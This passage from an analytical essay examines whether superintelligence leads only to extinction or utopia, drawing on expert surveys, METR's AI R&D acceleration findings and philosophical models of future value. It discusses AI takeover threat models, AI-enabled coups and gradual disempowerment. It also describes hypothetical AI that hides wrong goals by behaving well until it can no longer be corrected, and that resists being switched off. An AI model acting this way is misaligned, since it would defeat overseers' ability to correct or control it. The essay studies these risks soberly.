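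Two warnings from September 2026 also concerned different dangers. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported an estimate of the chance of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which people might survive.

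A p(doom) also leaves out what someone expects if doom doesn't happen. Ben, the other invented forecaster, gave extinction 15% and spread most of the rest over ordinary futures. A Kurzweil-like optimist might have the same p(doom) but give utopia the other 85%. Only the optimist holds the extinction-or-utopia view.

### Why the experts disagree

Computer scientists already disagreed by 1973 about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. That year, the AI researcher Donald Michie described a poll of 67 computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom cite. Of those who answered a question about this risk, about half called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

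In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with AI experience, two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other sees AI as an agent that may escape control and expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

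Field suggests that some of the sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to believe that people could always turn AI off. But the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's sample was also small, and the response rate was about 10%.

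Some of the written answers don't fit either cluster. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI. They saw the real danger as "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

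## Does the argument for only two outcomes hold?

Surveys show what people expect, but the extinction-or-utopia view also rests on an argument. *Charting the precipice*, an essay on giving priority to existential risk, has a compact version. Aligned AI would by definition be no threat, would most likely deal with every other existential threat, and would put humanity on course for a very long and valuable future. Without it, some catastrophe would probably kill everyone or ruin humanity's prospects for good. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

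1. AI will pass human level.
2. Takeoff will be fast.
3. The first superintelligent system will become a singleton.
4. Its goals will be fixed, and almost any goal will be fatal unless alignment succeeds.
5. If alignment succeeds, the future will be close to ideal.
6. Both outcomes are permanent.

A fast takeoff and a single winner rule out a long period in which many powers share the world. The claims about goals and success give the two possible outcomes, extinction and utopia, and the claim that the outcome is permanent rules out a later change from one to the other.

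The six premises support each other. A small lead, for example, is much more likely to produce a singleton if takeoff is fast. A sceptic who gave each premise an 80% chance and multiplied them to get 26% would therefore underestimate the argument's chance of being right. A false premise also wouldn't guarantee a moderate future, since humanity could die out even after a slow takeoff with a dozen competing systems.

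### How fast AI improves

The claim that AI will pass human level is the easiest to defend. Unguided evolution produced human intelligence, no known law of nature limits intelligence to the human level, and AI already proves new theorems. The best objection is that AI has improved most at tasks with answers that a computer can check, so it might become superhuman at mathematics and stay mediocre at running a school. Such uneven progress may only delay the day when AI is better at everything, but it would mean that AI overtakes people at different tasks at different times rather than all at once.

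The claim of a fast takeoff is more contentious. In Urban's second post, a machine slightly smarter than humans might need only hours to climb each step of his staircase of intelligence, and a little later it might climb four steps every second. Urban also gives the doubters' reply that each advance in intelligence may be exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel out the acceleration.

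AI progress up to late 2026 was spread over years. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and twelve hours by May 2026. This 1,400-fold increase took about four years. In November, METR, the evaluation group behind these measurements, reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

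This record is evidence against AI jumping from childlike to godlike intelligence in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence against a sudden takeoff after AGI, because people who expect an intelligence explosion expect slower progress beforehand, while humans still do most of the research. A better test is whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying how much AI research there had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic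 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when the benchmark analysis includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The finding supports the feedback loop. In terms of Bostrom's fraction, the effort going into AI has so far grown faster than the difficulty of improving it, at least on tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year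 away, and he expected it to go badly.

But twice the old speed is far from an explosion. A laboratory would have to work about 3,650 times as fast to fit ten years of progress into a day. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make a more moderate forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5%. From this they expect a century of technological progress within a decade. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Such a decade would be extraordinary, but people could still react to events.

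More workers don't help much if something else is holding up the work. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that tasks other than coding limit the overall gain, though some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time on such tasks, and AI can't speed those up, even instant coding can only double their output.

Choosing and testing new ideas may be one of these tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering in six days without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. These failures are evidence against an imminent explosion, but only weak evidence about 2028, given how quickly other abilities have improved.

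The evidence best fits a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, that may already be accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A takeoff lasting days is still possible, though nothing observed so far resembles one.

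### Whether the leader wins everything

Bostrom's case for a singleton depends on the speed of takeoff, because a lead that barely matters in an ordinary industry could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path three months apart. If AI's ability doubles every year, the leader's system is 19% more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times as capable.

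Many developers were competing in late 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and Chinese companies were only months behind the leaders. This is strong evidence against a singleton if takeoff lasts years, because rivals would have time to copy methods, hire each other's staff and buy similar chips. It is much weaker evidence if takeoff lasts weeks.

A leader might also pull away by keeping its methods secret. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could speed up other developers. The company evidently thinks it knows something that its rivals don't, and that they are close enough to use it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, so every company has reason to take humans out of the process. If they all did so at about the same time, there would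 be several very powerful systems. A government might then seize the systems or broker a merger, so a singleton could still form, but politics would have contributed to it as much as an intelligence explosion did.

### Whether almost any goal is fatal

The argument that a superintelligence's goals could be fatal comes from Bostrom's two theses. Together they suggest that a singleton, which has no rival to restrain it, would try to keep almost any goal it had, gather resources and stop people from interfering.

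The argument's weak point is the phrase "almost any". According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence *could* have nearly any goal, but developers don't pick goals at random. An example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, applies here, although they use it against a different argument. Almost every way of arranging matter fails to produce a working car, but it doesn't follow that General Motors will fail to produce one. Developers choose what to train a model on and correct it when it behaves badly. The outcome depends on the range of goals that this process tends to produce, which is much narrower than the range of possible goals.

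The comparison with cars also suggests a good reply. General Motors can crash a car into a wall, see what broke and recall the model. AI developers mostly see only how a system behaves, and a system with the wrong goal might behave well until nobody could correct it, as Turry did. If it then became a singleton, developers couldn't recall it. How often training produces such a system is an empirical question that the two theses can't settle.

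Even a machine that took control and cared nothing for people wouldn't necessarily kill them all. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which the machine preserves humans as humans have preserved giant pandas. That would be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have lost its future, but people would still be alive. Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports "humanity permanently loses control" better than "everyone dies".

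The premise also treats alignment as all or nothing, but a system might follow its makers' instructions well in most matters and badly in a few, or share human values about pleasure but not about freedom. The best defence of the all-or-nothing view is Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, which implies that even a nearly aligned system could ruin the future.

### Whether success means utopia

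In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment because an aligned superintelligence would solve every other problem. The view has some merit, since a machine wiser than any human that wanted to help could design cures, draft treaties and point out moral mistakes nobody had noticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that it could solve some of the remaining problems, but others would arrive before it did. Some solutions also have to be in place before then. For example, people need to agree to share power before one of them has all of it.

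Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the same pair, makes a more philosophical objection. It considers how large a target a near-best future would be if humanity survived but made no serious, coordinated effort to aim for it. It scores futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach, roughly the top one in ten thousand possible outcomes, is 1. A future scores 0.5 if having it for certain would be as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. A "eutopia" scores more than 0.9 and a "mostly-great" future more than 0.5.

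MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. For example, a rich and peaceful civilisation might mistreat billions of digital minds. Or it might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who have no friends and know nothing, which would be a disaster if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. The citizens might never notice, since most past societies practised some great wrong, such as slavery, that many of their members took for granted.

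They suggest that the value of the future may be the *product* of several factors, perhaps including happiness, freedom and diversity. Products fall quickly. If each of five factors reaches 0.7 of its maximum, the total is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.17$$

so a civilisation with a respectable score on everything gets only a sixth of the possible value. If one factor is zero, the others can't rescue it. In their own toy model, each of five factors takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034.

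These figures depend on multiplying the five factors. Averaging them would give the first civilisation 0.7, comfortably "mostly-great". MacAskill and Moorhouse defend multiplication by comparing a future to a life. A person with good friends, money and physical health but severe depression may be much nearer to an average life than to the best one. The comparison is persuasive for depression, but less so for a flaw such as a shortage of variety.

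Carl Shulman, a researcher, raised a different objection to the model in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a forum summary of the essay. If the future is so fragile that many things must go right, he wrote, people who fix one of them will still get the others wrong and end up with almost nothing. He argued that efforts to improve the future would matter far more in worlds where things tend to go right unless a catastrophe intervenes. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. A hundred factors at 0.7 each would leave less than a trillionth of the possible value, and fixing one would make no visible difference. With five factors, raising each from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the total from 0.17 to 0.59.

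Moorhouse, who posts as finm, added that the factors might rise and fall together, which matters a great deal for the extinction-or-utopia view. Suppose each of five factors has an even chance of being 1 or 0.4, which averages 0.7. If they vary independently, the expected total is still 0.17, and most futures score between 0.06 and 0.4. If one cause determines all five, half of futures score 1 and the other half score 0.01. The expected total rises to about 0.5, and the forecast has two peaks, even though neither involves extinction. A singleton that settled every important question at once could be such a cause. Separate institutions that made separate mistakes would tend to produce intermediate scores.

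The scoring system is also open to dispute. In what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Most people would choose this over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse share that intuition but conclude that it is mistaken.

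Their argument rests largely on scale. If value adds up, so that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what the reachable galaxies allow. Putting an upper limit on value makes utopia easier to reach, but creates a new difficulty if good and bad things have separate limits. Suppose one flourishing star system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit and, by symmetry, one miserable system is enough to get halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation of 10²² stars could then fall short of "mostly-great" because of the misery around just one of them.

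Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this and makes utopia a large target. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view is implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance could turn a vast civilisation from worthless to nearly perfect. But a reader who finds it even stranger to call the common-sense utopia nearly worthless can reasonably reject the scale. As a contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be today's world with all the harm and pain removed.

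So *No Easy Eutopia* weakens the philosophers' version of the premise more than Urban's. It gives good reasons to doubt that alignment would automatically lead to a near-best future. But Urban's readers were hoping for cures, long lives and an end to poverty, and a common-sense utopia would provide all of these. For them, the harder question is whether the people who controlled an aligned machine would share the benefits.

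A small target is also easier to hit if people aim at it. The companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), argues that the most plausible route to it is partial agreement about morality, combined with trade. A minority who cared about doing good could bargain for what they valued most, but others could extort them by threatening to create what they most wanted to prevent.

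### Two clusters or a spectrum

*Beyond Existential Risk* states the two-outcome claim precisely and calls it Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures form two clusters, one with low or near-zero value and one with high value. Very little probability lies between them, and no action can move a future outside both. Bostrom suggested a reason to expect this when he wrote that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". A society that passed some threshold of decency and wisdom would keep correcting its mistakes until it was close to the best possible.

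MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might work out what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. They also expect different groups to divide up the resources of space. If people who used those resources very well controlled 30% of them and everyone else wasted the rest, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, which is well inside the supposed gap between the two outcomes.

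One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, thought that division might have the opposite effect. Suppose 10,000 territories each have an independent 10% chance of being used superbly. The share used superbly will almost always be close to 10%, so the main uncertainty is whether humanity survives long enough to divide the territories. That would produce two outcomes, extinction and a civilisation worth about a tenth of utopia. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which *most* ways of locking in a worse future would leave less than 10% of the value available otherwise. This version is easier to believe and would still justify much of the attention existential risk receives, but it allows exceptions that could matter a great deal to the people living in them.

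The dispute has practical consequences. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse through authoritarian rule. If a free future in which humanity survives is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who considered only survival would choose the government, which is the worse option.

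### The balance beam as a probability model

Urban's beam can be turned into arithmetic. Suppose that each century brings a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of reaching secure survival, from which humanity can never fall. There is an 85% chance of staying on the beam for another century, but only a 20% chance of staying for ten, and less than 1% for thirty. The chance that extinction comes first is

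$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.05} = \frac{2}{3}$$

which leaves one-third for secure survival. Everyone eventually falls off one side or the other, as Urban said.

Adding a third lasting state, survival under bad or stagnant rule, with a 5% chance per century changes the eventual split to 50% extinction, 25% secure survival and 25% bad or stagnant rule. The first version produced only two outcomes because it included only two lasting states. All the figures in the table are invented.

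| Version of the beam | Extinction | Secure survival | Lasting bad rule | On the beam forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 67% | 33% | – | 0% |
| Three exits | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Three exits, but people escape bad rule at 5% a century | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Two exits, with both chances halving every century | 18% | 9% | – | 73% |

In the version with escapes, there are again only two final outcomes, because nobody stays under bad rule for good. But each period of bad rule lasts 2,000 years on average, longer than any empire in history. In the last version, danger and opportunity both shrink so fast that humanity will probably stay on the beam indefinitely. The argument therefore holds only if no third state is permanent and the chances of leaving the beam don't shrink too fast.

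Supporters of the extinction-or-utopia view can't easily dismiss the third outcome, because they need something to make utopia last. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how AGI could do this. A system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check later versions against the original. This would work whether or not the constitution was good, so if it could protect a utopia for a billion years, it could protect a tyranny for as long. MacAskill and Assadi think this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

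A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that even AGI could keep a society from changing. As it kept learning, the meaning of its concepts might shift, so that "protect freedom" slowly came to require something different. It might also sometimes have reason to act at random, which would make change possible. Backups are only a partial answer, because they preserve the original wording but can't guarantee that a later machine will interpret it the same way. This doubt applies equally to permanent tyranny and permanent utopia, but not to extinction.

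The table doesn't mention AI. Its percentages could all come from asteroids, wars and ordinary politics, and the long-run split would be the same. The claim that superintelligence *decides* the outcome means that it greatly raises the chance of leaving the beam at a particular time. Suppose the century in which it arrives brings a 60% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of secure survival. The eventual split is still two to one, but the chance that a single century settles it rises from 15% to 90%. Bostrom's argument about the very long run can't show which of these cases is real. To show that, Urban needs the premises about takeoff, a single winner and goals.

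### Predicting two results without knowing what will happen

Urban wrote that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do, but also that it will probably bring humanity either extinction or utopia. We can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without knowing the moves, but only because we know the grandmaster wants to win. The premises about a superintelligence's goals and its success in achieving them are meant to supply similar knowledge. A reader who doubts those premises can't defend the prediction by saying that a superintelligence is unpredictable, because that gives no reason to rule out outcomes between the two extremes.

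Doubt about the argument raises the probability of the outcomes between extinction and utopia. Suppose someone can't decide between Ann's forecast, which puts 80% on the two extremes, and Ben's, which puts 30% there, and gives each equal weight. The combined forecast puts 27.5% on extinction, 27.5% on utopia and 45% on the three outcomes in between, where Ann had put only 20%. Extinction and utopia are still the two most likely individual outcomes.

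*Beyond Existential Risk* considers a defence of acting as if there were only two outcomes. If the best futures would be vastly better in a world with only two outcomes, that possibility might dominate the decision even for someone who thought it unlikely. But the same reasoning favours ever wilder theories. A theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest would lose out to one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, and that theory would lose out to one on which it is ten billion times better.

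## Which outcomes and problems does the view leave out?

Urban's balance beam could easily include a third outcome, in which humanity survives under lasting bad rule. Whether it should depends on how such a future could come about. Researchers have described several ways this could happen, along with other futures that fit on neither side of the beam.

### People who use AI to seize power

When Urban imagined bad people getting hold of a superintelligence, his examples were ISIS, Iran and North Korea. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the systems that AI companies use internally, focuses more on the companies themselves. They could acquire cyberweapons and intelligence analysis to match a state's, without the checks and balances that restrain a democratic government.

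Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to fire and clerks to process arrests, and any of them can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could remove this obstacle. A coup that once took many conspirators might then need only a small group with very advanced AI. Power could also shift without a plot if a government came to depend on one company's systems for its most critical operations.

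AI enforcement that could preserve a utopia could also preserve a dictatorship, which might then outlast any earlier tyranny. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

A country might also become dominant just by growing, because a small lead matters more when growth accelerates. The same is true of laboratories in a fast takeoff. Suppose country B is always one year behind country A on the same path, and that the first doubling of output takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on. A's output is 5% higher than B's at the start, 20% higher after 15 years and twice as high after 19, even though B is still only one year behind.

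*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a useful test for these stories. Concentrated power isn't catastrophic in itself, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe from it has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. The coup story's explanation is that automation removes the people who would have refused to take part. The growth story is weaker, because a country can be twice as rich as its neighbour without enslaving it.

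Urban sets human misuse aside because bad people would lose control of the machine too, but this reasoning holds only while alignment is unsolved. If engineers learn to build a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner, someone trying to seize power could control one too. For this reason, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control.

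### Institutions that stop needing people

Humanity could also lose control without a coup or a rebellious machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. The second reason is easy to miss because institutions have always needed these things.

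In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A café serves coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because someone finds their work worth paying for. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages, and the café no longer has a commercial reason to serve them. A firm that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose its business to one that doesn't.

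Governments similarly depend on taxpayers. A state funded by oil revenue needs its taxpayers less and can buy the loyalty of its elite and its army. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI companies to behave in much the same way. Taxing those companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, could make this worse, because citizens would come to rely on the state for their living just as it stopped needing their taxes.

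This could end in relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their comforts and may be richer than today, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but which are marginal groups within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food, because machines put the same resources to more profitable use.

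The comfortable version is neither extinction nor utopia. The harsh one could end in extinction, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, thinks it probably will. In 2024 he estimated, as a personal judgement, a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that kills everyone, through pollution, resource depletion or war.

Alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent any of this, because every AI system could be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

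In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in this story hardly resist. The only feedback in it makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies strike, vote, protest and sometimes fight, any of which could change or reverse the trend. He makes the same objection to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks accumulate until society collapses permanently.

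Kulveit and colleagues can reply that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't, and that a state with good enough AI could predict a protest and stop it before it began. This is more convincing about the end of the process than the beginning, when workers and voters still have plenty of power, so early resistance could decide the outcome. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring either, since he thinks the expectation of superintelligence could set off major social conflict before anyone builds it.

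### Takeover with survivors

Paul Christiano distinguishes AI takeover from extinction. In 2023 he published a list of personal estimates about what would follow AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post, presents them as diagrams.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years, from any cause | 20% |
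| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years | 46% |

On these figures, about half of AI takeovers leave most people alive. Extinction is less likely than the death of most people, because by "most people" Christiano meant more than half of humanity. He put the chance of a spoiled future at 46% and the chance that most people die within the decade at 20%, which leaves at least a 26% chance that the future is spoiled but most people survive the decade.

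Christiano warned readers to treat his probabilities as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. The distinction between extinction and survival without power matters more than the exact figures. A machine that cared about people only very slightly might still spare them if keeping them alive took almost no resources, but they might not have decent lives. Urban's beam leaves out a future in which people are safe and fed but permanently powerless.

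### Worse than extinction

Urban treated extinction as the worst outcome, but some futures could be worse. He came close to discussing one in a digression on consciousness, where he asked whether shutting down a trillion simulated human minds would be like switching off a laptop or "a genocide of unthinkable proportions". He did not pursue the question because the post was about risks to humanity.

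If digital minds can suffer, their owners might copy them by the trillion and treat them as equipment. Owners could do this without malice if they were indifferent to the suffering and had a profitable use for the minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts the rights of digital beings among the questions that people should start settling before an intelligence explosion. A cruel ruler whose power never ends could also cause mass suffering, and Christiano's 46% covers both that outcome and much milder kinds of tyranny.

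Nobody knows how likely futures of endless mass suffering are, partly because nobody knows whether a digital mind can feel anything. But leaving them out can change which policies seem good. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction would welcome a policy that replaced a 1% chance of extinction with a 1% chance of such a future.

### Several powers in balance

Superintelligence might also arrive in several places at once, with no one strong enough to rule the rest. That could happen if takeoff is slow enough for rivals to keep up, or if people arrange it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

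A balance of power would protect people against a single tyrant or a single faulty machine, but it would also keep everyone competing. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by MacInnes and others on how competition affects states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Critch and Stuart Russell describe a commercial version in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they complete deals faster. Eventually a group of these companies trades only among itself, neither employing people nor selling to them, and has no business reason to keep them alive.

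Peace would be harder to keep if events moved faster. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's sped-up Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy gets twenty minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the world averages more than one nuclear close call a year. Nielsen adds that superintelligence would make dangerous technologies easier to build. If so, a treaty among five governments wouldn't help much against a small group that could make a plague. The arguments for extinction and for utopia don't show whether a balance of powers is more likely to last for generations or to end in one of those extremes.

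### The problems on the beam

Urban borrowed an image from Bostrom in which every invention is a marble drawn from an urn. White marbles are harmless or useful, red ones do harm, and a black one would end humanity. Red marbles include weapons of mass destruction, which could kill hundreds of millions of people, but Urban doesn't discuss red marbles further after explaining the colours.

Jobs are a good example. Urban trusted that some system of redistribution would follow mass unemployment. He then reported Bostrom's view that people would be owed the payments, because everyone shares the risk of building superintelligence, whether they like it or not, and so should share the reward. That is a decent argument about fairness, but it doesn't explain why the owners would pay.

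The harm to workers could also begin long before superintelligence. A student who expects machines to do accountancy in ten years may decide not to train, and employers may stop training people for the same reason. With fewer new accountants, firms have more reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this cycle can start before machines are good enough to do the work.

Surveillance is already growing in democracies as well as dictatorships, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Voters might accept it because it may well reduce crime, but the same cameras and software can identify the organisers of a strike. Deepfake pornography, automated propaganda and biased decisions about loans or jobs also hurt people. None of these harms determines whether humanity goes extinct or reaches utopia, unless indirectly, but people may live with them for decades.

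Laws and institutions get even less attention in the posts, though they affect every route described so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty for institutions with a second thought experiment, in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments, courts and regulators would have a tenth of the time to think about a century of inventions.

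The two-outcome picture may also influence what people build. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticise the dominant vision of AI, in which large autonomous systems outperform humans at more and more tasks. They argue that this vision tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. Urban asked whether a godlike AI would be a nice one, but Siddarth and colleagues would rather not build one. They prefer systems that help people create and cooperate.

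### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, rejects the choice between utopia and catastrophe. Its definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize both utopians and dystopians for treating AI like a separate species that is autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

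Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation. They sort people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. People who take the first seriously but not the second are technological determinists. This group includes many heads of AI companies, as well as some of the industry's fiercest critics, who try to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology down. Urban's posts also belong there, because the superintelligence he describes overrides every institution in its way.

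Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions and ordinary reform set much of the pace of progress, so there is a long middle period in which people's choices matter. In medicine, for example, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while a defender of the status quo replies only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask whether testing could be faster, perhaps with computer simulation, and which rules would have to change.

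The position has moved closer to that of its opponents in one respect, as Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. However, they see a widening gap between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also make resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, as central as alignment.

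Bottlenecks give the normal-technology argument strong grounds for expecting slow, uneven change across most of society, including hospitals and schools. The argument is weaker for an AI laboratory, which can use a new model in its own research without a clinical trial or a licensing board's approval, and for an army, which might skip some of its usual procedures in a hurry. It therefore gives weaker grounds for ruling out a dangerous concentration of power in the few places where the bottlenecks are smallest.

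### The defenders' arithmetic

Defenders of the extinction-or-utopia view can accept that all these problems are real and still put extinction first. Urban appealed to the next million years of human lives. If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives eighty years, that is 100 trillion lives, or 12,500 for every person alive today.

Count the lives of everyone now living as one unit of value, so that the future is worth 12,500. A law that made every present life 10% better would be worth 0.1. A safety measure that cut the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth

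$$0.0001 \times 12{,}500 = 1.25$$

or more than twelve times as much. Even a cut ten times smaller would narrowly beat the law. With trillions of digital minds in the sum, the margin would be enormous.

If future lives count as much as present ones, the multiplication is sound, but it depends on the unstated assumption that the law has no effect on the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a handful of people gain control of the most advanced AI, and that the risk of extinction is 20% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall risk is then 13%. A law that reduces the chance of such control from 30% to 20% lowers the overall risk to 12%. On the defenders' scale, that one-point reduction is worth 125, a hundred times as much as the safety measure.

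These figures are invented, but the link between the two dangers is plausible. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about small groups seizing power, argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use humans to keep it in check, so a misaligned system would find it easy to take power for itself. Concentration could also lower the risk of extinction, because a careful developer with no rivals might take more time over safety. A law against concentration would then raise that risk. Telling these cases apart takes knowledge of politics and institutions, which people overlook when they consider only the end state.

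A defender can adapt the view by judging every policy, including those on jobs and monopolies, by its effect on the risk of extinction. This keeps the principle that the largest stakes come first, but it conflicts with Urban's advice that existential risk is the only thing worth obsessing over, if "existential risk" means studying the machine and ignoring the society around it. Nielsen thinks even work aimed directly at the extremes can backfire, because much alignment research also speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

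Futures full of suffering complicate the calculation further because they could be worse than extinction. A future with 100 trillion miserable lives might be worth minus 12,500. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to that future would then lower the expected value by 125, even though anyone measuring only survival would count the change as a success.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

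In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses such risks, discusses the editorial at length. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry. One said the wonderful stories in Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't show that it poses the greatest risk.

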